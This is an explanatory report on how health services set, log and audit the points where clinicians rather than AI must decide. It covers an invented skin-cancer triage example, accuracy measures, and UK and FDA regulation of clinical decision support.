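# Deferral points for clinical AI in public health systems: how they are set, logged and audited

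## What a deferral point is, and who is responsible for it

A deferral point is the place in a care pathway where a clinician, not an artificial intelligence (AI) system, must make the decision. A care pathway is the series of steps a patient goes through for a particular problem, from the first appointment to treatment or discharge. Health services use AI at many of these steps, such as reading scans and photographs or drafting the notes of a visit. Much of this software is clinical decision support (CDS), which gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient's care. Some of it makes decisions for certain patients without a clinician. In both cases, someone has to set in advance which decisions stay with clinicians, and someone has to be able to check later that clinicians actually made them.

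### One photograph, three designs

In an invented example, a general practitioner (GP) refers a 58-year-old woman with a mole on her shoulder to the urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer. A nurse photographs the mole using a smartphone and a magnifying lens, then uploads the picture to an AI system. The system returns a label, "benign" or "suspicious", and a risk score between 0 and 1. This pathway is similar to the one that the National Health Service (NHS) in England has for DERM, a skin lesion system from Skin Analytics. What happens next depends on how the service divides the work between the AI and its dermatologists.

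In the simplest design, the AI only advises. A dermatologist looks at every photograph alongside the AI's label and score, and decides every case. The deferral point comes immediately after the AI's output for every patient. If the dermatologist thinks a mole looks suspicious and books a biopsy although the label is "benign", that is an override, a clinician's decision that departs from the AI's output.

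The weakness of this design is automation bias, a well-studied tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because no prompt came. The dermatologist may send the woman home with a cancer after too readily accepting a "benign" result, or because software that only flags suspicious moles did not flag hers.

Moleanalyzer pro, an advisory product of this sort, gives clinicians extra information for deciding whether to do a biopsy. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and technologies for the NHS, left it out of an assessment of AI for urgent skin referrals because sorting those referrals is not its intended purpose. A device's intended purpose, called "intended use" in the US, is the use its manufacturer declares, and it determines how regulators treat the device.

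An advisory system saves dermatologists little time if they still open every case, so a service may let the AI decide some cases and defer the rest. The service then needs a deferral rule, which states the condition that triggers a deferral. Here the rule might send a case to a dermatologist if the score is 0.05 or above, or if the photograph is too blurred to score. The woman's mole scores 0.03, so the system discharges her from the urgent pathway and sends a letter advising her to come back if the mole changes. No clinician has looked at her photograph, so this is an autonomous decision, meaning an AI output that takes effect for a patient before any clinician has reviewed it. The next patient's mole scores 0.30, so the case goes to a dermatologist. Each such transfer of a single case is called a handoff. The share of cases that the AI decides without deferring is its coverage.

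The rule and the handoff can fail separately. A threshold may be too high, so that cancers fall below it. Or the threshold may be right, but the referral lands in an inbox that nobody opens.

In the remaining design, the AI decides and a clinician checks afterwards. A clinician's review of a case that the AI has already assessed is called a second read. If the discharge letter is held until a dermatologist has seen the photograph, the AI's output has not yet taken effect, and the woman is in much the same position as under the advisory design. If the letter goes out on Monday and the dermatologist looks on Thursday, the AI has discharged her autonomously, and the dermatologist can only call her back. People use "second read" for both, so a specification that promises one without giving its timing omits what matters most to the patient, which is whether a clinician reviews her case before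 the AI's decision takes effect.

A service can also switch from one design to another without any change to the software. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals new to DERM to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use once they have local confidence in it. The design depends on the service as much as on the product, so a regulator who has examined only the product has not seen the whole design.

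### Sensitivity, specificity, predictive value and prevalence

Whether the AI can safely discharge anyone depends on how often it is wrong and in which direction. The table gives invented numbers for 1,000 patients on the woman's pathway.

| AI label | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 48 | 380 | 428 |
| Benign | 2 | 570 | 572 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease (here, cancer in 50 of 1,000 patients, or 5%). Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the AI flags (48 of 50, or 96%). A miss is a patient with the disease whom the AI or a clinician classes as free of it; the AI has two misses here. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the AI labels benign (570 of 950, or 60%). Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of patients labelled benign who don't have the disease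 (570 of 572, or 99.65%). Coverage is the share of patients the AI handles without deferring. If it discharges everyone it labels benign and defers the rest, its coverage is 57.2%.

For someone holding a discharge letter, NPV is the figure of interest. It is also the easiest to misread, because it moves with prevalence:

NPV = specificity × (1 − prevalence) ÷ [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

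Suppose the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used in a clinic where 20% of patients have cancer. Of every 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer and the AI misses 8 of them. It correctly labels 480 of the other 800 as benign. NPV falls to 98.4%, so one benign label in 61 is wrong, up from one in 286. In practice, sensitivity and specificity may also change, for example if the second clinic sees smaller and earlier cancers.

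Low prevalence similarly makes a system look better than it is. Software that labelled every mole benign would have an NPV of 95% in the first clinic but would find no cancers. An NPV is close to useless as evidence for a deferral rule unless the sensitivity and prevalence are reported with it.

The AI's figures also differ from the pathway's. If the AI discharges patients on its own, the two patients whose cancers it missed go home, however good the dermatologists are. The dermatologists may also miss some of the 48 cancers the AI passes to them. If they miss three, the pathway finds 45 of 50 cancers, a sensitivity of 90%. Under the advisory design, a dermatologist can catch the two cancers the AI missed, but only by overriding its benign label. If the dermatologists accept every benign label, the same two patients go home, even though the AI has formally decided nothing.

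Checking only a sample of cases afterwards can easily overlook rare misses. A random tenth of the 572 benign cases has about a one in five chance of including at least one of the two misses, and the checker must then recognise it.

### Who oversees the manufacturer, and who oversees the hospital

Most of the responsibility falls on the manufacturer, which makes the system and declares its intended purpose, and the deployer, the health organisation that uses it. The manufacturer may set a deferral point in the instructions, but the deployer has to build it into daily work. In most countries, different bodies supervise manufacturers and deployers.

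In the UK, the regulator for medical devices, as for medicines, is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), whose job is to make sure that these products work and that their risks are acceptable, according to its *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). NICE separately assesses whether the NHS should use a device. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), for example, allowed DERM into teledermatology services while researchers gather more evidence. NHS England, the national body that leads the health service, then advises hospitals on how to introduce such a system.

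The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates care providers in England, including hospitals, and can prosecute them for unsafe care. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates patient safety incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame or liability. It gives witnesses a legally protected "safe space" to speak. HSSIB has already opened an investigation into hospital use of ambient voice technology, which listens to consultations and drafts the notes.

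Some of these responsibilities are about to change. The Health Bill now before Parliament would abolish NHS England. Its statutory duties on patient safety would pass to the Secretary of State, according to *Health Bill* (2026), a fact sheet from the Department of Health and Social Care. The bill had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by late October, and The Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026) called for further amendment at that stage. The government had also planned to merge HSSIB into the CQC, but dropped the idea in October after patient safety managers objected that staff might speak less openly to an investigator inside the regulator, as Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) recounts. A hospital that names NHS England in its safety documents should expect to revise them.

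None of these bodies is responsible for the whole deferral point. To address this, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in 2025, proposed a model of shared responsibility in September 2026. Contracts between manufacturer and provider would set out the risk controls that each side takes on. The aim is that frontline staff should not be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" (HTN, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). HSSIB welcomed the approach in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026). The government has not yet formally responded, so a deployer who wants such a clause still has to negotiate it.

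Responsibility is divided more sharply in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the sale of medical devices but does not run a health service, and it says it has no authority over a physician's or nurse's practice. Under the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), the device laws likewise do not limit a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device for any condition, though the government keeps its existing powers over sale, distribution and labelling. The FDA can therefore clear a device on the basis that a physician reviews each result, but if a hospital then lets results through unreviewed, noticing this will mostly fall to someone other than the FDA.

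In the United States, this responsibility is split among several bodies. States regulate medical practice (Health Law Advisor, *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*), and state boards license and discipline doctors. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the large federal insurance programmes, sets conditions that hospitals must meet to receive its payments. The Joint Commission, an independent organisation, accredits hospitals against its own standards.

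Public systems have further overseers. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the hospital system of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), is part of the federal government, so it must also follow rules from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on areas such as health and safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment. An agency must test a high-impact system before deployment, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. The agency must stop any use that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer has waived the requirement. A system can still be high-impact with a clinician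 in the pathway, because OMB counts the risks of AI whether it "merely informs" a decision, partially automates it or fully automates it. That range covers all three ways of handling the woman's photograph.

Much then depends on who classifies the tool. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) describes two general-purpose chat tools that staff were using for clinical notes and summaries. VA leaders compared the tools to search engines and did not class them as high-impact, so the safeguards did not apply. Yet the VA did class a purpose-built scribe, which also drafts clinical notes, as high-impact. The inspectors reviewed 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another and judged 79 of them clinical. They also found that the AI teams had barely coordinated with VHA's National Center for Patient Safety. The VA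 has since given the center a seat on an AI subcommittee and plans to finish guidance on clinical use of the tools by April 2027.

In the European Union, each member state organises its own hospitals and oversees its own clinicians. A manufacturer generally needs a certificate from a notified body before it may CE-mark and sell a device above the lowest risk class. Notified bodies are independent assessors, many of them private companies, which national authorities designate and supervise. DERM holds a certificate for class III, the highest risk class. National authorities also monitor devices on the market, receive reports of serious incidents and can restrict or withdraw a product. The European Commission proposes the legislation, issues guidance with the member states and runs the common device database, but it does not approve individual devices.

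### Three things to establish about any deferral point

Anyone specifying or checking a deferral point needs to know where the boundary is written, whether the handoff happened, and whether the clinician's review was genuine. These questions require different kinds of evidence, and answering one does not answer the others.

The written boundary may be spread across the manufacturer's statement of intended purpose, the hospital's local procedure, and the hazard log, which records the foreseeable ways a system could harm patients and the controls for each. These documents can conflict. A manufacturer may declare a device fit for autonomous use while the hospital's procedure requires a second read, and the software's settings may match only one of the two.

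The main record of whether a handoff happened is the event log, which automatically captures what the AI and the clinician did in each case. The VA had no comparable log for its chat tools and could not tell afterwards which clinical notes AI had helped to write. VA OIG searched the incident reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is poor evidence of safety because staff may file an incident under the patient's outcome without ever identifying the tool's part in it, according to the patient safety center's lead on AI.

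Whether a clinician really reviews each case is the hardest thing to establish, because the review can weaken in practice while the written deferral point stays the same. This report calls that weakening erosion. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, discusses an article by the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II, who argues that oversight of medical AI already relies too heavily on a "human in the loop", the individual clinician who is supposed to review each recommendation and use it safely. The British public still wants that human there. The National Commission heard from more than 12,000 people, and meaningful human oversight was one of the conditions they attached to their support. A count of overrides alone can't show whether oversight is meaningful. If a month's event log for the advisory design holds 572 benign labels and no overrides, the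 dermatologists may have studied every photograph and agreed, or they may have stopped looking.

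## What the NHS and UK regulators require

No UK law requires a clinician to review everything a medical AI system produces. Any duty to review comes from one of several sets of rules, each managed by a different body. The requirements differ, and a hospital has to meet all those that apply to its system.

| Rules | Who must follow them | What they require of human review |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Manufacturer | Only what the manufacturer writes into the intended purpose and instructions |
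| DCB0129 and DCB0160 (NHS safety standards) | Manufacturer (0129), deployer (0160) | Nothing specific, though review often serves as a control for a hazard |
| NICE and NHS England conditions | Deployer | Depends on the product |
| Professional codes | Individual clinician | Responsibility for decisions made with AI |
| Radiation regulations (IR(ME)R) | Employer and its staff | A recorded clinical evaluation of each exposure |
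| Data protection law | Deployer | Meaningful human involvement in significant decisions, with exceptions |

### Device law and the declared purpose

In Great Britain, software is a medical device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Northern Ireland follows the EU's regulations instead. The intended purpose comes from the labelling, instructions and promotional material, including websites and adverts, according to the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). A general disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not exempt software whose promotional material implies that it is for diagnosis.

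Devices fall into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. An independent body must certify products in class IIa and above, while class I manufacturers generally declare compliance themselves and register the product with the MHRA. The classification rules come from a 1993 European directive, and software that meets none of the specific rules for higher classes is class I by default. HTN reports that the National Commission found many AI products in class I on their manufacturers' own declaration, which leaves regulators and hospitals with a limited understanding of the products' risks and benefits. The Commission believes some of these products may need more oversight than self-registration before use on patients.

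The 2002 regulations contain no general rule that a clinician must check a device's output. Review is part of the device's regulatory position only when the manufacturer declares it, for instance by describing the product as an aid for a dermatologist who makes the decision. A hospital that then lets results through without review is using the device outside its intended purpose and takes on risks that the manufacturer did not assess. The regulations deal mainly with putting products on the market, so the MHRA, like the FDA, is unlikely to be the first to notice such use.

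Telling clinicians in the manual to review all results is also a weak way to ensure that they do. Such an instruction is a warning, which the MHRA ranks as the lowest level of risk reduction. The MHRA expects manufacturers to reduce risk by design first, including the risk of foreseeable misuse. One such design measure is software that blocks a discharge letter until a named clinician has opened the photograph.

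### When a promise of review keeps a product outside device law

Whether an AI scribe is a medical device can depend heavily on its declared purpose. The MHRA's July 2026 guidance on ambient voice technology gives nine examples, five of which are not medical devices. These five products transcribe a consultation, summarise it, sort its content into fields such as a medication list, match clinical codes to spoken terms, or draft a discharge letter. In each case, a clinician reviews the output and the product adds no clinical suggestions.

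The other four are devices:

- a scribe with an "insights" option that can suggest diagnoses or treatments, whatever its disclaimers
- a plain summariser whose manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning"
- a report-drafting tool that analyses test results and proposes diagnoses for a clinician to review
- an agent that saves its transcript to the patient record unreviewed, works out which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them

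The advertised summariser is identical in function to one of the unregulated products, and only the marketing claim separates them.

Promising clinician review is therefore not enough to avoid regulation, since the tool that proposes diagnoses is a device even though a clinician reviews each one. But every unregulated example includes review, and the MHRA gives no example of a plain summariser that files its notes unread, so it is unclear whether such a product would be a device. A manufacturer that wants to stay outside device law has good reason to write clinician review into its product description. If the product only drafts, the manufacturer does not have to register with the MHRA and has no statutory duty to monitor the product in use or report serious incidents.

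The product's legal classification also stays the same if doctors stop reviewing its output. In the MHRA's view, user misuse does not in itself create a new intended purpose, so a scribe does not become a medical device because a hospital's doctors sign its drafts without reading them.

The MHRA's guidance does not cover the safe use of products that are not medical devices, and refers readers to NHS England. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter from NHS England to trusts that the MHRA's chief executive also signed, says that users remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving the scribe's output before anyone relies on it for care. Boards should assure themselves that staff are trained, that someone is accountable for the review, and that the trust has considered automation bias. They should also have a process for noticing when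 a new function might change the product's regulatory status. Trusts are not asked to measure how often clinicians correct a draft, or to report the results.

NHS England keeps a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. Until July they needed a class I device registration to join it, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. That requirement was a weak safeguard because manufacturers mostly declare class I status themselves, though it did bring them within the MHRA's remit. Critics quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* object that the new position relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The CQC could ask about scribes when it inspects a hospital, and HSSIB's investigation may produce some evidence. For now, routine checking of the promise is left to the hospital, which benefits from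 the time saved.

NHS England also expects scribes to start creating discharge summaries and ordering medicines or tests, and it wants trusts to buy products that connect to the electronic patient record so that they can support these functions. A software update could therefore turn an unregulated drafting tool into a medical device after a trust has bought it. The manufacturer has to reassess the product at every change, but a deployer would be unwise to rely on the manufacturer to notify it.

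### The clinical safety standards

A scribe that is not regulated as a medical device is still a health IT system, so the NHS's two clinical safety standards apply to it as they do to DERM. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy and use the systems, including hospitals and GP practices. Both standards date from 2009, and the current versions, from 2018, extended them to medical devices.

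Each standard requires a risk management process under a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in the subject. The team identifies hazards, estimates how severe and how likely the harm from each would be, adds controls, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It records this work in a hazard log. A clinical safety case report then presents the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The hospital starts from the manufacturer's documents but can't simply adopt them, because DCB0160 covers the hospital's own staff, clinics and computers.

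Hazard logs usually list human review as a control. Suppose the log for the skin cancer pathway includes the hazard "AI labels a melanoma benign and the patient goes home". The manufacturer first rates the likelihood as medium, then lowers it to low because a dermatologist reviews every benign label. The hospital then has to check whether its own dermatologists can do that. It needs to know who reviews when the usual consultant is on leave, whether the letter waits for the review, and how often reviewers catch this kind of error. Without evidence on those points, the safety case for the lower rating rests on an assumption. A careful safety officer could object under the standards, but the standards set no minimum for an effective review.

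They also contain little that is specific to AI. NHS England accepts in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that AI and ambient voice technology carry new kinds of risk that the current standards "do not adequately address". Between January and July 2025, it ran 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All of them wanted to keep the standards mandatory, and all identified AI governance as a gap. Participants also considered current enforcement insufficient and asked for clearer consequences when organisations ignore the standards.

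Health bodies must only "have regard to" the 2018 versions of the information standards, meaning that they must consider them and should have a good reason for departing from them. "Mandatory" therefore overstates the present legal position. This was the original duty under section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which Parliament has since strengthened. Since 7 July 2025 the section has imposed a duty to comply with information standards, and since 5 February 2026 it has allowed that duty to cover IT suppliers. NHS England explains that the 2018 versions still carry only the original duty, though future revisions are likely to use the new powers.

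Those revisions depend on a consultation that closed on 11 September 2026, according to the DCB0160 entry in NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018). NHS England has promised to publish a report on the responses with a proposed approach to revision, but no outcome appears to be public as of early December. A hospital writing a safety case now should work to the 2018 text but expect its successor to place stricter requirements on the hospital and its supplier.

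### Conditions on use, and the clinician's own duties

NICE and NHS England can set far more specific conditions for a single product than a general standard can. They may restrict a product to certain patients, require more evidence, or set out how clinicians should check its output, as NHS England does for DERM. These conditions work mainly through funding, procurement and professional expectation. A hospital that ignores one has not necessarily broken the law, but it would struggle to defend the decision if a patient were harmed. NHS buyers also use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a national checklist that includes the manufacturer's DCB0129 documents.

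The last layer applies to the clinician personally. The General Medical Council, which registers the UK's doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they make with AI, as with any other tool. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted letter is therefore responsible if it gives the wrong dose. *Good medical practice*, the council's guidance, also requires doctors to work within the limits of their competence and to keep clear and accurate records. Nurses and other registered professionals have similar codes.

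An NHS trust is normally liable for its employees' negligence, but each clinician holds their own professional registration. The professional codes do not limit how many AI outputs one clinician may review in a session. A hospital can therefore meet the requirement for human review on paper by assigning it to a dermatologist with 90 other cases that afternoon, and leave the dermatologist responsible for the result. The better safety officers will treat reviewing time as part of the control and record it in the hazard log.

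### X-rays, scans and the radiation rules

The law comes closer to requiring a human reader for X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionising radiation. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, or IR(ME)R, require the employer to take steps to ensure that the record includes a clinical evaluation of the outcome of each exposure. The regulations do not explicitly require a human to write the report, and they were not drafted with AI in mind. But an "operator" normally carries out the clinical evaluation, meaning a person whom the employer has entitled to do the task and who has had adequate training for it. Software fits that description poorly, so the safer reading is that a trained person must make the evaluation, though AI may contribute to it.

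That person can be a radiologist, a reporting radiographer, or an emergency doctor who looks at a wrist X-ray and writes the finding in the notes, if the employer's procedures allow it. IR(ME)R sets no minimum effort for the evaluation, so a reader who endorses the AI's "normal" after two seconds may leave the same entry in the record as one who studied the image.

The rules do not apply to the woman with the mole, because photographs do not use ionising radiation. Ultrasound and MRI are outside the rules for the same reason. A hospital therefore has a specific legal obstacle to letting AI report chest X-rays alone, but no equivalent obstacle to letting it discharge patients with suspected skin cancer. Anyone planning autonomous reporting of "normal" X-rays in England should consult the CQC, which enforces IR(ME)R there, before settling the design.

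### Automated decisions under data protection law

Data protection law applies to both cases, and it is the part of UK law that deals most directly with whether human review is real. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026.

The new articles concern "significant decisions", which have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Such a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, including health. The Secretary of State can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

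The Act made solely automated decisions easier to justify for most kinds of personal data, but not for health data. A significant decision that relies even partly on health data may be solely automated only if the patient has given explicit consent or the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. In the second case, the decision must also be necessary for a contract with the patient, or required or authorised by law. NHS bodies usually process records on the ground that they need the data to provide care, which alone does not permit a solely automated decision.

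Discharge from an urgent cancer pathway looks like a significant decision, though a trust could argue that a patient who keeps her GP and can come back has lost little. If a dermatologist examines the woman's photograph and decides, the decision is not solely automated. If the AI discharges her without anyone looking, and discharge is a significant decision, the trust needs explicit consent or a specific legal basis. A second read three days after the letter has gone probably does not change that, because human involvement counts only if it is part of making the decision.

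The advisory design avoids solely automated decisions only as long as the dermatologist really decides. The data protection regulator has long held that token human involvement does not count, so a clinic whose staff accept every label without reading it may be making solely automated decisions without having chosen to. Erosion can therefore change the legal position here, although it does not affect a scribe's device status. It would be hard to prove from outside, because the patient sees a letter with a consultant's name on it and has no reason to complain.

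Even when a solely automated decision is lawful, the trust must tell the patient about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In practice, the trust needs to explain in the discharge letter that software made the decision and give a phone number for someone who can reverse it.

### What the National Commission proposed

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare examined this arrangement and reported on 10 September 2026. Its evidence included responses to an open call, summarised by the MHRA (2026), which drew 761 responses, about two thirds of them from individuals. HTN reports that 73% of all respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient on safety and performance standards, and 65% wanted more done to monitor products after sale. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures reflect the opinions of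 people with a strong interest in the subject and can't be generalised to the whole country.

The differences between groups are more informative:

- On safety and performance standards, 81% of patients and public respondents considered the framework insufficient. A majority in every other group agreed, but only 5% of industry respondents disagreed strongly that it was sufficient.
- On innovation, 77% of patients and the public rated the framework too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents rated it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Healthcare professionals leaned towards "loose" (52% to 37%) and healthcare providers towards "restrictive" (48% to 38%).
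- On liability, 75% of patients and the public called existing law unfit for AI, as did about half of professionals and providers. Most industry respondents (62%) saw gaps in law that otherwise works.

Clinicians and the organisations that employ them thus disagreed about which way the rules err. This matters because clinicians are supposed to act as the safeguard, while their employers decide how much time they have to do it.

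Opinion was much less divided on human oversight. The MHRA found a strong consensus in the written answers that AI should support professionals and should not be fully responsible for clinical decisions. Industry respondents also supported keeping a human in the loop. According to the MHRA, the Health Foundation's workshops with 78 members of the public reached a similar position, with accuracy as the top priority and human oversight as a critical condition. These findings leave open how much review is enough and what should happen if a system is more accurate alone than with a tired clinician checking it.

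The Commission's best-known proposal is staged authorisation, which it compared to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would enter the NHS under close supervision and tight limits, and would gain fuller authorisation once evidence from real use showed that it performed safely. HTN reports that early deployments would go to providers that could show they were ready for AI. For a deferral point, this could formalise the gradual start that NHS England already advises for DERM. The evidence for fuller authorisation would have to come from the supervised stage, so a trust that kept poor records of what its reviewers did would have little evidence to submit.

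The Commission also wanted devices to be monitored throughout their working lives, rather than relying on a single approval. Haris Shuaib agreed, because performance can change once a system is in routine use. His company, Newton's Tree, sells such monitoring and works in NHS hospitals, but the point is sound. Even an unchanged model will perform differently if a hospital buys new cameras or its GPs start referring different patients. The Commission's other recommendations include fines for manufacturers that break the rules and a public search tool for safety information about individual devices.

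The Commission went further on advanced AI capable of autonomous decisions, saying its oversight should "mirror" the assessment of healthcare professionals, according to HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*. The commissioners had planned to discuss papers on professional practice and on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal, at the same meeting in April, according to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026). The scribe that orders tests by itself is a small example of agentic AI.

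The comparison is appealing because senior doctors supervise a junior doctor, widen what she may do as she shows competence, and can narrow it again. A device certificate has no such gradations, and it is poorly suited to a system that can attempt almost anything a user asks.

The proposal also has limits. An examination works for doctors partly because someone who can manage the cases in the exam can usually manage similar ones on the ward. That inference is less secure for software, which may fail on a case that any student would get right. A fault in a model can also reach more patients than one doctor's bad habit, because it can affect every hospital using the model at once. An update can change a model's abilities overnight, which does not happen with a doctor. A professional regulator can suspend a doctor, who has a strong personal interest in avoiding it, but a sanction for software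 has to fall on a company or a hospital. The proposal therefore still needs to establish who is accountable for the system's decisions.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). Acceptance does not itself change the law, and some of the commitments are cautious. Ministers will "explore" staged authorisation (Robinson, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, 2026), and a full implementation plan is due by spring 2027. The MHRA has promised draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by the end of December 2026. In 2027 it will consult on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them (Healthcare Today, *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full*, 2026). That consultation could reopen the questions of how to treat scribes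 and which products belong in self-declared class I.

The MHRA has opened applications for the third phase of its AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and regulators test approaches together. This phase focuses on how to monitor devices after deployment. Until new rules arrive, a trust negotiating its own contract can cite the July letter in which NHS England told boards that, for ambient voice products, they should already be securing the right to audit compliance, address poor performance and manage changes each time the AI model is updated.

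## What the FDA requires

The FDA decides whether software is a medical device partly by considering whether a clinician can check the software's advice. If it is a device, the intended use that the FDA authorises sets out what the software may decide and what it must leave to a clinician.

### Four criteria for staying outside device law

Congress created an exemption for some clinical decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software is exempt only if its manufacturer intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

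1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiogram (ECG).
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
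4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria but, unlike the statute, is not legally binding. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, differs from the 6 January version only in deleting some leftover references to time-critical decisions. The 6 January version replaced guidance from 2022.

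Because of the rule on images and signals, much clinical AI remains subject to US device law. Photographs of skin count as medical images, so software that sorts moles is a device even if a dermatologist re-examines every picture. The same is true of software that analyzes X-rays, CT scans or pathology slides.

Numbers from the patient's record are harder to classify. A single blood glucose result is medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum, and its examples show only roughly where the line falls. Software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings fails the criterion, but software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood panel and suggests intravenous fluids can meet it.

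Only software that advises health professionals can qualify. Software that recommends treatment to patients or their carers is a device, though under separate policies the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some of these products.

### When one recommendation is enough

The FDA reads the third criterion as covering software that offers options and leaves the judgement to the clinician. Software that gives a prioritised list of treatments for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, meets the criterion, but software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment directive does not. In 2022 many simple tools failed the criterion under this reading, because the FDA treated a risk score for a particular disease as a specific output.

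Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA calls this policy enforcement discretion and illustrates its limits with pairs of nearly identical products.

| What the software does | FDA does not intend to enforce | FDA still oversees as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts cardiovascular events | Future events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | An event in the next 24 hours |
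| Recommends a care pathway for back pain | Chronic low back pain | Acute pain from trauma or another emergency |
| Predicts death around a lung transplant | Risk at 90 days and one year, for planning | Risk during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements |
| Drafts a summary for a radiology report | From the radiologist's own findings | From the image itself |
| Recommends an antibiotic | From symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also from spectroscopy data |

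The difference is urgency in the first three pairs and the type of data in the others. The cardiovascular score also loses its protection if the manufacturer adds genetic data with no established relevance to the prediction.

Enforcement discretion is easier to withdraw than an exemption, because the FDA can end it by revising its guidance. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can remove an exemption without a new act of Congress by issuing a final order, after notice and a comment period, which finds that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The FDA has not reviewed the accuracy of either kind of product, so a supplier's statement that its risk score "does not need FDA clearance" may be correct, but it is not evidence that the score works.

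### Why urgent software is a device

A score for the next 24 hours might use the same inputs and kind of calculation as a longer-term score, but the clinician has less time to check it. Under the fourth criterion, the FDA excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions because the clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" of its advice. It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user cannot adequately consider other information.

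In 2022, the FDA put this reasoning about time pressure and automation bias under the third criterion, as reasons why software was doing more than supporting a recommendation. The new placement fits the statute better. Congress wrote nothing about urgency, but it did require that the clinician can review the basis of the advice, and a person with two minutes to act often can't.

Having enough time is not sufficient. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer also explain, in plain language:

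- who the software is for, and for which patients
- which inputs it uses and how good they need to be
- how the developers built and tested it
- what is missing or unusual in this patient's data

Two of the FDA's examples show that whether software counts as a device can depend on the information it gives the clinician. One product, which is not a device, ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies and gives the oncologist the full study reports and the reasons for the ranking. Another ranks treatments for depression in much the same way but does not provide the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. It is a device, even though its advice is not needed urgently.

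The FDA does not define "time-critical" or give a cutoff in hours, and its examples leave a wide gap between 24 hours and 90 days. It classes software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical without saying how far ahead the software predicts. A manufacturer whose product predicts deterioration over the next three days, or readmission within 30, therefore has to argue by analogy. Software that prompts quick action is not always a device. An alert about low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, can be exempt, but software that assesses the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote is a device.

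The exception for a single recommendation has a similar gap. The manufacturer will be the first to judge whether only one option is clinically appropriate, or whether the alternative diagnoses are "highly improbable".

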